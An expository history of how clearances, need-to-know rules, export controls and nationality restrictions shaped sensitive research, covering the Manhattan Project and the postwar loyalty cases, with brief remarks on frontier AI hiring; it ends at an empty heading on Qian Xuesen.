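# How security clearances and nationality rules have affected research in sensitive science, from the Manhattan Project to frontier AI

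## How access rules work and how their effects can be measured

Since the Second World War, the United States government has restricted on a large scale who may work on sensitive science. Before 1940, American scientists exchanged results almost freely, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook for the officials who decide what nuclear information stays secret. In early 1940, a few physicists began withholding their nuclear fission results from journals because they feared helping Nazi Germany build a bomb. Government secrecy soon covered radar and other weapons research, and much of it continued after the war.

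The government has four main tools: security clearances, the need-to-know rule, export controls, and criminal or administrative investigation. These tools now also affect frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and recruit heavily from abroad.

### Clearances

A security clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. People cannot apply on their own; a federal agency must first decide that a job requires classified access and then sponsor the person who will do it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). The candidate fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers. Adjudicators, who must be federal employees, then weigh the findings against 13 guidelines. Several cover matters such as debt, drugs or crime,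 and others cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Adverse information under one guideline does not automatically disqualify a candidate, since adjudicators also consider how old it is and what might excuse it. A rejected candidate can appeal within the agency, but courts generally do not review the outcome.

The ordinary clearance levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in increasing order of the damage disclosure would do. The Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own scale for Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations defines Restricted Data as information about designing atomic weapons and about making nuclear material or using it for energy. Q access covers Restricted Data at every level, while L access covers only the part classified as Confidential. A Top Secret clearance does not include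 Q access.

Only citizens can hold a clearance. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) allows a "limited access authorization" for a non-citizen with rare skills that a mission urgently needs, if no qualified citizen is available. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor's employee with such an authorization cannot access Top Secret information, Restricted Data, or anything that officials have not approved for release to the employee's own country.

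Waiting is a large part of the burden of getting a clearance. In fiscal year 2019, the fastest 90% of cases took an average of 125 days for Secret and 172 for Top Secret. The U.S. Intelligence Community tells applicants in *Security Clearance Process* to expect its whole procedure, which can include a polygraph and a medical examination, to take 9 to 12 months. These figures may be going out of date. In June 2026, officials at the agency that runs most background checks said AI was cutting the time for checks from months to hours, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. Employers cannot avoid the wait by clearing staff in advance, because the rules forbid contractors from building up a reserve of cleared people.

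### Need to know and compartmentalization

A clearance only makes a person eligible to see classified information. To see a given document, a contractor's employee must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and must need the information for their own task, a condition called "need to know." Compartmentalization applies the same idea to a whole project by dividing it so that each group knows its own part and little of the rest. Nuclear weapon data, for example, is divided into numbered "Sigma" categories. Under a 2010 Department of Energy order, even a person with Q access had to have a valid need to know before seeing anything in Sigma 14 or 15.

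For working scientists, need to know can matter more than the clearance itself. In open laboratories, Quist writes, scientists often get outside news through a "technological gatekeeper", a well-connected colleague who picks up ideas elsewhere and passes them on in conversation. Classified fields seem to lack such people, and information travels mostly in written reports. Quist suggests need to know as a possible reason, since two scientists in the same organisation can hold equal clearances and still not be free to discuss a problem.

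### Export controls

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods, and they cover much unclassified work. The State Department administers one set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for military items. The Commerce Department administers the other, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for items with both civil and military uses.

Both contain a deemed-export rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, even in a briefing or laboratory tour, counts as an export to that person's country. *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* applies the EAR's version of the rule to source code but not to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.63 Foreign person* defines a foreign person as someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. The term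 is narrower than "foreign national", which includes green-card holders, and much narrower than "foreign-born".

An employer that intends to release controlled technology to a foreign national, which counts as a deemed export, needs a licence only if sending the same technology to that person's home country would require one, according to the *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Research meant for open publication generally falls outside the controls. The EAR do not govern hiring, so a company may employ anyone with the right to work, but it must keep them away from the controlled technology until any required licence arrives. Each application covers one person, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 Just Security article.

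ITAR and the EAR also determine nationality differently. The EAR count only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so in the bureau's example they treat an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain as British. Under ITAR, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release to a person is an export to every country where they hold or have ever held citizenship, or hold permanent residence, so a release to the same person is also an export to India. The State Department's policy is to deny ITAR licences for Chinese nationals.

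### Investigation

Clearances and licences apply before a person gets access, and investigations come afterwards. Prosecutors can bring charges for espionage, unlicensed exports or false statements to a funding agency. An agency or a university can also open an administrative inquiry without a criminal charge, and the researcher may still lose a grant or a job as a result.

Many such inquiries concern whether a scientist told a federal funder about foreign appointments, money or membership of a foreign government's recruitment programme. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, directs agencies to share information about violators with one another and with law enforcement. *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, reproduces a passage of the memorandum that also encourages agencies to consider alerting other funders to significant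 concerns before a final determination. A researcher may therefore face consequences for a suspicion that later proves unfounded. Colleagues who hear about it may drop a collaboration or leave, though nobody has accused them of anything. Such a change of behaviour among people who were never charged or barred, but fear that they might be, is called a chilling effect.

### One researcher at three stages

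Lin, a hypothetical researcher, is a Chinese citizen who comes to the United States on a student visa to study infrared sensors, then gets a green card and later becomes an American citizen.

| | Student visa | Permanent resident | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Not eligible, apart from a rare limited authorization | Not eligible, with the same rare exception | Eligible if an agency sponsors her |
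| Need to know | Rarely relevant, since she has no clearance | Rarely relevant, for the same reason | Confines her to what her task requires |
| Export controls | Open research is free; controlled EAR technology may need a licence; ITAR licence applications face denial | No deemed-export licence needed | No deemed-export licence needed |
| Investigation | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Lin's access changes most when she gets her green card. She can then study sensor designs that her employer previously had to hide from her, although her knowledge, family and loyalties have not changed. Citizenship later makes her eligible for a clearance, but having parents in China can still raise a concern under the foreign-influence guideline, and she may wait longer than a colleague from Ohio or be turned down. The Department of Energy does tell its staff that dual citizenship alone is not a counterintelligence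 indicator. No immigration or citizenship status formally exempts a researcher from investigation. A naturalised professor with a visiting post in Shanghai has more to disclose, and so more chances to make a mistake, than one who has never worked abroad.

Published statistics often don't distinguish these stages. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group would include Lin at all three stages, as well as an American-born researcher with a doctorate from Oxford. The share who are foreign persons, and so could be subject to a deemed-export rule, must be smaller, but it can't be calculated from this estimate.

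### Secrecy and nationality

Lin's case involves two kinds of restriction. Secrecy rules limit what anyone, even a cleared citizen, may learn or publish, while nationality rules limit who may take part, whether or not the work is secret. People often confuse the two, probably because a clearance system imposes both, but each also occurs without the other. A weapons laboratory staffed only by citizens still limits which secrets each employee may see, and the Energy Department may place extra conditions on non-citizens who want certain unclassified nuclear information, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1017.19 Access limitations*.

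Secrecy and nationality rules hinder research in different ways. Secrecy limits who can see a result, so fewer people can check it, build on it, or notice that another group has already done the same work. Nationality rules limit who can do the research in the first place. We can therefore learn little about the effects of one from evidence about the other. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor in nuclear work, complained that it had trouble staffing its projects because scientists expected to do only classified work and to lose the chance to publish. Secrecy caused this recruitment problem, which would have arisen even if every applicant had been born in the United States.

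### What to measure

Three outcomes matter most for judging these regimes.

The first is the quantity and quality of research. The usual measure is the number of papers per researcher, weighted by how often other scientists cite them. Patents are an alternative for applied work. Citations are a crude guide to quality. Few outsiders can cite classified work, so the rate of errors discovered later would be a better measure of its quality, but nobody records it.

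Recruitment and retention are easier to count, at least in principle. The simplest measure is the share of researchers who leave a laboratory, a field or the country each year, ideally alongside the number and origin of applicants. Participants in the National Academies workshop put these movements near the top of their list of things to track.

Safety culture means an organisation's habits of letting hazards come to light and acting on them. A workable measure is the number of near misses that staff report, meaning events that could have done harm but did not. The workshop's participants proposed this measure for security incidents, and it suits reactors and chemistry laboratories equally well. The number is hard to interpret, though. If a site has no reports, it may be very safe or its staff may be afraid to report, and one has to look at the actual accidents to tell which.

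### Why the effects are hard to establish

Most secret research output can't be counted. A laboratory that classifies its best results will appear unproductive in any database of papers. Quist quotes a research manager at a weapons laboratory who thought that "far more progress is actually evidenced" in unclassified fields than in classified ones. The manager may well have been right, and was better placed than most to judge, but classification is designed to hide progress, so unclassified fields would tend to show more of it even if they hadn't made more.

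New access rules also tend to coincide with wars and changes in funding. American scientists accepted strict secrecy in the 1940s just as the government began to spend far more on their work. Quist reports a view that the 1946 decision to release wartime research on microwave electronics and computers greatly increased the American lead in both. It may have, but the United States also had military money and intact laboratories when much of Europe had neither, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes. A comparison group of similar researchers over the same years whom the rule did not affect helps to separate them.

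Nobody can observe the losses that a rule prevents. Theft of fundamental research often leaves no trace, as participants told the National Academies, so counting cases measures neither the real risk nor the success of prevention. Even known spying may go unpunished, because prosecutors sometimes drop charges that they could prove only by revealing secrets in open court. A year without a documented theft could mean that the rule worked well or that no rival wanted what it protected.

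So the security case deserves more weight than the limited documentary evidence for it suggests. It rests largely on secrecy's ability to delay rivals. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned after an international conference in 1955 that a country which reveals everything and learns nothing in return will struggle to stay ahead. How long secrecy can delay rivals depends on how close they already are. Within a few weeks in March and April 1939, three groups in three countries independently worked out roughly how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Hiding that number would have gained very little time, but hiding an engineering detail that took years of trial and error could gain much more.

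Testimony has its own bias, because the people who complain are a selected group. Scientists who lost a post have good reason to write about it, while those who moved to another field, never applied, or found the rules tolerable leave no record. People with opposite aims have also warned that scientists would leave. The Atomic Energy Commission blamed secrecy for its staffing troubles in 1949, and in the 1950s its chairman, Lewis Strauss, argued that the best scientists would quit the weapons laboratories if the government stopped testing bombs.

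Official statistics can also be unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the clearance data of seven agencies and found more than 60% of what it reviewed unreliable. GAO concluded that 86% of the figures on how long clearances take were inaccurate, and that much of the data Congress and the public received for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Government figures on subtler effects need at least as much care. A study with a good comparison group should count for more than a raw total, and a raw total should count for more than a recollection, even an eminent person's.

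## The Manhattan Project, 1940 to 1945

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Early in 1940 Britain's most urgent secret research was on radar, and physicists at the University of Birmingham were doing an important part of it. Their colleagues Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls could not take part, because Frisch, an Austrian, was legally an enemy alien and Peierls, who came from Berlin, had only just become a British subject. Few officials expected uranium to matter in the war, so the two were free to work on it instead.

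Most earlier estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb assumed natural uranium and were in tons. Frisch and Peierls calculated how much a bomb would need if it used pure uranium-235, the isotope (variety) that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and splits most readily. A chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape through the surface before splitting another nucleus, so the smallest sphere that can sustain one has a radius of roughly the distance a neutron travels between fissions. Frisch and Peierls took that distance to be 2.6 centimetres and calculated that the sphere's mass, called the critical mass, was about 600 grams.

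This was much too low. *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of the laboratory that designed the bomb, gives the distance as about 10 centimetres and the critical mass as about 15 kilograms for uranium-235 inside a shell that reflects neutrons back. But an aircraft can carry 15 kilograms as easily as 600 grams, so the error did not change the conclusion.

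The memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists. The committee at first kept both authors out of its discussions because of their origins. In July 1941 it reported that a bomb could be ready in about two years. According to the online history *The Manhattan Project*, this report helped the American effort start making better progress.

The alien rule deserves little credit for this. It freed the time of two very able people only because officials had underrated uranium. American officials were warier. Three Hungarian-born physicists, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, attended the first meeting of the government's Uranium Committee in October 1939, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, and the science administrator Vannevar Bush later excluded foreign-born scientists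 from the committees, and little happened for two years, according to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*. Nationality was not the only obstacle. Briggs also failed to pass on an early draft of the MAUD report, and Gregory Breit, who coordinated research on fast neutrons, was very secretive about that work, according to Quist. Together, these obstacles probably delayed the Americans significantly.

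### Clearing the people the project needed

The Army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. The FBI checked every worker for a criminal record and suspicious connections, which could take several weeks, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). At the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, formal clearance was so slow that from September 1943 staff could supplement it by vouching for one another's loyalty.

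Nationality rarely kept out anyone the project badly needed. Enrico Fermi, an Italian, was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942. His team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor that December, and he became an American citizen only in 1944. Britain naturalised Frisch quickly so that he could go to Los Alamos with its scientific mission, which began arriving in December 1943. Joseph Rotblat joined the mission while still a Polish citizen. Niels Bohr, a Dane, visited as a consultant under the name Nicholas Baker. Groves relied on British assurances about members of the mission instead of investigating them again.

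The visitors' contributions justified admitting them. Hawkins and colleagues credit Bohr with reviving research on fission itself, which the laboratory had neglected under the pressure of production. The British mission also helped with implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. One member, James Tuck, suggested shaping the charges as "lenses" so that their blast waves would converge. The British consultant Geoffrey Taylor warned that the boundary between two materials becomes unstable when the lighter one pushes the heavier one, and his warning helped change the bomb's design.

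Groves was also fairly tolerant of left-wing politics. According to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Groves knew some of the scientists had communist links but realised that strict political tests would hurt the project. In July 1943 he overruled his security officers and had them clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, as "absolutely essential to the project". (Oppenheimer lost that clearance in 1954.) David Hawkins, who administered personnel security at Los Alamos and later wrote the wartime volume of its history, had belonged to the Communist Party in California.

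Scientists could remain under suspicion after receiving a clearance. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls that Army agents woke John Kemeny, a young Hungarian-born mathematician, in the middle of the night and questioned him under bright lights because they had heard that his father was a communist. Agents also followed Szilard. In June 1943, security officials proposed to stop because they had found nothing, but Groves refused, arguing that one letter every three months would be enough to pass on vital information.

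### How compartmentalization worked

Civilian scientists introduced compartmentalization, although many Manhattan Project scientists blamed the Army for it. In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a new body under Bush, adopted a strict need-to-know rule to convince the armed forces that professors could keep secrets. Quist reports that the committee's secretary later thought the practice had probably gone too far, but that it had also made the services more willing to share their secrets.

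Under Groves, the practice reached every level of the project, and most workers knew only their own job. Factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. William Wilcox, a chemist there, could refer to uranium only as "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. Managers cut up factory blueprints and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could infer the purpose from the paperwork. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon.

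The project also restricted what its sites could tell one another. Under rules of June 1943, named representatives of Los Alamos could discuss chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear measurements with the Chicago laboratory, but not the design of weapons or of production reactors. Only three people at Los Alamos were allowed to know when large amounts of bomb material would arrive. The Los Alamos governing board complained that it could not draw up a sensible schedule with the information it had, and that delays would certainly follow. An outside review committee noted that Los Alamos had learned "somewhat by accident" of uranium hydride, a possible bomb material.

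Groves thought that compartmentalization also kept people at their work. He testified in 1954 that if the leading scientists saw the whole project, they would find too much of interest in it and never do their own jobs.

### What compartmentalization cost

Szilard had done more than anyone to start nuclear secrecy, by persuading physicists to withhold their papers, but he later became one of its harshest critics. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had stopped American scientists from realising, in the autumn of 1940, that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. British scientists, who could talk to one another, worked this out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard said that if the Americans had realised it in 1940, they "most likely would have had [atomic] bombs ready before the invasion of Europe". According to press reports, the committee was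 told that the delay was eighteen months.

The dates do not support so large a delay. The Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944 and the first bomb test took place in July 1945, so Szilard's claim requires a saving of at least thirteen months. By his own account, though, the crucial idea reached Washington only about nine months late. Starting nine months earlier is unlikely to have saved thirteen months, because much of the work was building enormous factories. Szilard also dated compartmentalization from November 1940, so it had little time to cause a failure that same autumn. Compartmentalization could well have delayed the bomb by some months, but the evidence that it prevented a bomb before the invasion is weak.

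Szilard had a better case in thermal diffusion, a way of enriching uranium that the Navy had been developing since before 1942. Groves knew of the Navy's pilot plant by December 1942, but the Manhattan Project took no interest in the method until June 1944. According to Szilard, at least two scientists broke the rules to tell Oppenheimer's staff about the work, and the staff then officially requested information they already had. The Army built a plant, and an Army representative told senators that it had shortened the war by a week. Secrecy was probably only part of the reason for the delay, since the MAUD Committee, whose members could talk freely, had also dismissed thermal diffusion.

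### The Los Alamos colloquium

Many of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted for Los Alamos had already worked under compartmentalization and strongly opposed it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a compromise in which the staff could talk freely inside the laboratory but accepted unusually severe restrictions outside it. This compromise was one reason for choosing a remote mesa. For about a year and a half, staff could not travel beyond the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency, and from December 1943 censors read their mail. Oppenheimer, not the Army, was responsible for security policy, so officers could not control what the scientists told one another.

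The most controversial part of the arrangement was a weekly colloquium. Anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend, and a regular listener would get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Speakers usually avoided matters of more military than scientific interest and sometimes left out numbers. Even so, the official history concedes that the colloquium was hard to justify on narrow technical grounds and says its main value was in maintaining a sense of common effort.

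Everyday conversation probably solved more problems. Before Los Alamos opened, Richard Feynman, a young physicist from Princeton, toured the research groups in Chicago to learn what each was doing. He later recalled suggesting a new approach to one group, which then solved in half an hour a problem it had worked on for three months. Free exchange mattered more in the summer of 1944, when measurements showed that the simpler "gun" design, which fires one piece of bomb material into another, would not work with plutonium. Los Alamos reorganised around implosion that August, creating two new divisions that had to share staff and equipment. Strict limits on sharing information between groups would have made this much harder, though no other laboratory attempted the same work under such limits to provide a comparison.

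The closest thing to a measurement of how secrecy affected the work comes from the young soldiers who ran the laboratory's IBM calculating machines. They had completed three problems in nine months, and the Army had told them nothing about the purpose of their work. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain it to them, they worked nights, invented better methods and completed nine problems in three months. The explanation was not the only cause of this ninefold increase in speed. Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who had become too absorbed in the machines to manage the group, and the soldiers also began running two or three problems at once.

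### The danger at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization may also have put lives at risk. The fullest account is Feynman's, told decades later by a man who enjoyed a good story.

Oak Ridge was producing its first tiny amounts of enriched uranium and practising the chemistry for larger ones. Its staff kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, an Italian physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on visiting. The Army objected that information from Los Alamos should stay there, but eventually gave in. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way and, when they said yes, whether it might explode.

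The Army knew about critical mass and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified uranium, but it was relying on the amount for dry metal. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235, so a solution needs only a small fraction of that amount, which Feynman put at a tenth or even a hundredth. Reaching critical mass in solution would probably cause a criticality accident, an uncontrolled chain reaction whose burst of radiation can kill people nearby, rather than a nuclear explosion. According to Feynman, the Army first responded that Segrè's visit had proved the danger of letting information in, because now everyone was upset.

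Oppenheimer asked Segrè to note every place in the plant where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated safe limits for solutions and Feynman's group for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to deliver the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes piled in one room, for example, but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall, and neutrons can pass through a wall. The fairly simple remedies were to spread the boxes out and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

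A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant's engineers these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules" that they didn't understand. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Once the engineers knew how neutrons behaved, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant so that no single stuck valve could let too much uranium build up. Months later they showed Feynman the blueprints. He pointed to a symbol he was unsure of, asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, and happened to have found a real flaw.

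Other sources support only part of the story. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that staff at Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, had learned of the problem only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. But Quist doubts that the danger was real. J. M. Googin told him in 1988 that the staff already knew about criticality and had designed their equipment for it. The plant adopted a larger safety margin that the visitor suggested, but later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe.

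The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both Feynman and Quist place the first visit before the plant had much enriched uranium, so the danger lay in what the workers were going to do later. Googin vouched for the process equipment, while much of Feynman's alarm concerned storage. Enriched uranium dissolved in water can certainly sustain a chain reaction. Los Alamos deliberately started one in a small reactor in May 1944, and a solution in a drum at Y-12 caused an accident in 1958. Feynman's claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up is too strong, but it seems clear that the people handling the uranium got no advice from those who best understood the hazard until the Army made an exception to its rules.

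### Leaks and spies

Manhattan Project security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, which draws on the project's official history. These totals don't measure how many secrets the officers protected. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 agents investigated several Southern clergymen whose sermons mentioned the energy in uranium-235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

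Secrecy's clearest success against Germany came when scientists censored themselves, before the Army was involved. In 1940 they withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that publication might have corrected their mistake. But a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped printing nuclear research and concluded that the research had become secret.

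Soviet intelligence infiltrated the project much more successfully than German intelligence did. At least three people at Los Alamos passed information to the Soviets, and American security caught none of them during the war.

| | Nationality | Route to clearance | Work at Los Alamos | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born, British subject from 1942 | British mission, on Britain's assurance | Theory of implosion | Confessed in 1950; prison in Britain |
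| Theodore Hall | American by birth | Project clearance; recruited from Harvard at 18 | Implosion experiments | Questioned by the FBI in 1951; never charged |
| David Greenglass | American by birth | Project clearance as an Army machinist | Parts for the explosive lenses | Confessed in 1950; prison in the United States |

Fuchs did the most damage. According to Shapin, he seems to have known little about making plutonium but gave the Soviets a lot of information about the bomb's design. Britain had interned him as an enemy alien in 1940, then released him for secret work, although its security service had an old German report that he was a communist. He was well liked at Los Alamos, where Feynman once borrowed the car that Fuchs drove to Santa Fe to hand over secrets.

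Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union vary. In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. Their first test was in August 1949, so his estimate implies that the spies saved them two to three years. Nobody can verify these estimates, because there was no Soviet project without spies to compare. Soviet scientists also avidly read the Smyth Report, the American government's own account of the project, which was published within days of Hiroshima.

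A delay of a year or two would still have helped the United States considerably. Some of the project's leading scientists accepted this in November 1945, when Groves asked them what to declassify. According to the Los Alamos physicist John Manley, they thought there were probably good reasons for tight control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country disastrously over perhaps twenty.

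### What a stricter nationality rule would have changed

A rule admitting only American citizens would have excluded Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass. Hall also reported on implosion, so the Soviets would still have learned of the method, though in less detail and with less chance to check one spy's account against another's. They would therefore have lost only some of the time that spying saved them.

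A citizens-only rule would also have excluded Bohr and the whole British mission, as well as Fermi and Segrè until they became citizens in 1944. Segrè had spotted the danger at Oak Ridge, and he also led the group whose measurements showed that the plutonium gun would fail. Somebody else might have discovered both problems, but perhaps not in time. Limiting the project to people born in the United States would have done far more harm, because it would have excluded Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, along with Teller, Wigner, Szilard and the mathematician John von Neumann, whose proposal for a faster implosion persuaded the theorists to take the method seriously.

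A political test would have been better targeted, since Fuchs had been a communist in Germany and Greenglass had belonged to the Young Communist League. But if applied consistently, it would also have excluded Oppenheimer. Closing the colloquium would have done little to stop Fuchs, because he worked on the theory of implosion and needed to know much of what he gave away.

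## Scientists who lost their clearances, 1946 to the 1960s

During the war, Groves cleared people with communist connections when the project needed them. After the war, officials depended less on any one scientist and were more worried about Soviet spies, so the same connections could end a career.

### How clearance became a condition of work

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the nuclear programme from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and created the category of Restricted Data. The FBI had to investigate a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before the AEC could let them see this data. The rule covered AEC employees and the university and company staff on AEC contracts. A physicist without a clearance could still teach and do open research, but could not work on weapons or most reactors. Physics Today's *Edward Condon and the cold war politics of loyalty*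 describes how security requirements that began as temporary wartime measures became a permanent part of physicists' lives.

In March 1947 President Truman added a loyalty programme for all federal employees, including those with no access to secrets. The social psychologists Jahoda and Cook (1952), in *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought*, explain how the loyalty test differed from the security test. A "security risk" was someone who might not keep information to themselves, perhaps only because they talked too much when drunk. Doubt about a person's loyalty was more serious, since it implied they might become a spy, and it barred them from every agency. Yet people judged to be security risks had fewer protections. An agency could suspend them without telling them the specific charges, and they could not appeal to anyone outside the agency.

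The loyalty test also became stricter. At first an agency needed reasonable grounds to believe that an employee was disloyal. From May 1951, "a reasonable doubt" about loyalty was enough, so officials could reopen cases that had ended in the employee's favour.

### How a case ran

A case usually began with an FBI report. Investigators looked for "derogatory" information, such as membership of a group on the Attorney General's list of subversive organisations or "sympathetic association" with one. If the AEC then suspended a clearance, the employee could answer written charges before a local security board, with a lawyer and witnesses. Gellhorn, a law professor at Columbia University, wrote in *Security, Loyalty, and Science* (1950) that the employee could then appeal to the AEC's Personnel Security Review Board. Employees often could not find out who had informed on them, let alone question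 the informant.

People applying for their first AEC clearance got no hearing, so the procedure protected established scientists better than young ones. Yet a refusal could harm a young scientist as much as losing clearance harmed an established one. In a 1951 review of Gellhorn's *Security, Loyalty and Science*, Rava compared the effect of a refusal to that of a loyalty dismissal on a long-serving employee.

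Scientists who won their cases could still lose their clearances later. In 1948 a congressional subcommittee called the physicist Edward Condon, director of the National Bureau of Standards, one of the weakest links in atomic security. Officials cleared him more than once. But in 1954, when he was working in industry, the Navy suspended his clearance just after a review board had restored it, and Condon gave up trying to get it back.

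The Supreme Court did not intervene until 1959. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, had lost his job with a military contractor after the Navy withdrew his clearance, based partly on statements from informants he never saw. The court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. In 1960 President Eisenhower gave contractors' employees a right to a hearing, with some opportunity to question their accusers.

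### Walter Gellhorn's survey

Gellhorn made the most ambitious attempt of the period to work out how these rules were affecting science. He spent two years on the research, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, and interviewed many scientists, administrators, defence officials and educators. He treated secrecy and loyalty checks as separate problems, each with its own harms.

Gellhorn thought the main harm of secrecy was lost criticism and exchange. Government laboratories repeated one another's work because their staff could not easily talk. According to *Too Much Security?* (Ratner, 1950), a review in Harvard's student newspaper, private groups sometimes published discoveries that the government had classified. In those cases, secrecy kept the result from the Soviet Union for no longer than from other American laboratories. Gellhorn thought officials should classify a subject without hesitation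 if its only significance was military, but should be slow to do so if it merely had some military use.

Gellhorn found that able people were avoiding government work because they could not publish, which is how scientists make their names, and because of what he called "fear of the smear", the worry that an investigation would damage a person's reputation whatever it found. The AEC could open more fields to publication, but that would not reassure a chemist who had once signed a politically suspect petition. Official sources support the complaint about publishing better than the one about investigations. Besides the AEC's own complaint of 1949, Quist cites a 1970 Defense Department report that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it increasingly hard to recruit the most brilliant people. By 1970, though, the Vietnam War had given scientists another reason to stay away.

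According to Rava, secrecy also held back the schools of "nucleonics", or applied nuclear science, that could have trained new nuclear scientists in large numbers. By the early 1950s the AEC had opened most of theoretical physics to free publication, but not the theory of fission, reactors or neutron diffusion, the subjects a reactor designer most needs to learn. Students faced loyalty checks too. From 1949 Congress required an FBI investigation of new AEC research fellows, even those whose work was entirely open. A 1950 proposal would have extended such checks to scientists on government contracts. Harvard's physicists warned that the damage to morale would outweigh the benefit of catching the very rare disloyal applicant, according to World History Commons' *Harvard Physics Department asserts that investigations threaten national security, 1950*.

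Gellhorn blamed the loyalty order's chilling effect for the end of the American-Soviet Medical Society and its journal, the *American Review of Soviet Medicine*.

His interviews are good evidence that scientists had these fears, but much weaker evidence of how many stayed away, because he could not interview a representative sample of those who never applied, and industry was also attracting scientists with better pay. He reported that some scientists whom the government dismissed later made significant discoveries for other employers, so the government lost useful people, but the country may still have benefited from their work. American universities also awarded far more physics doctorates in the early 1950s than before the war, so any deterrent did not stop the profession from growing.

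### The case for the programmes

In *Program for a Democratic Counter Attack to Communist Penetration of Government Service* (1949), William Donovan, who had run America's wartime intelligence service, and the lawyer Mary Gardiner Jones defended the idea of screening but admitted that the loyalty programme was "hastily improvised". They argued that the Communist Party differed from other parties because it demanded obedience and put itself above the nation, so membership was evidence of what a person might do if Moscow gave an order. They did not claim that radical opinions were dangerous in themselves. They answered critics who compared the programme to earlier red scares by pointing out that the wolf does eventually come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

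The fear of Soviet espionage was justified. Soviet cables that American codebreakers deciphered and the government published in the 1990s show that Soviet intelligence had recruited many American communists, including some federal officials. Even critics of secrecy accepted some of it. A Time cover story complained that the public could not tell whether the AEC spent its money well, but called the secrecy "absolutely necessary".

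Gellhorn answered that the loyalty investigations had not found a single spy. He argued that the government should hunt for espionage, judge loyalty by what people did, and require clearances only for sensitive jobs. The Fuchs case supports him, since the deciphered cables, not a loyalty board, led investigators to Fuchs. But a count of spies caught leaves out any whom screening deterred. The argument from party discipline is strong for current party members but much weaker for people who had left the party years before or who merely had communist friends, and the programmes investigated many such people.

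### Qian Xuesen

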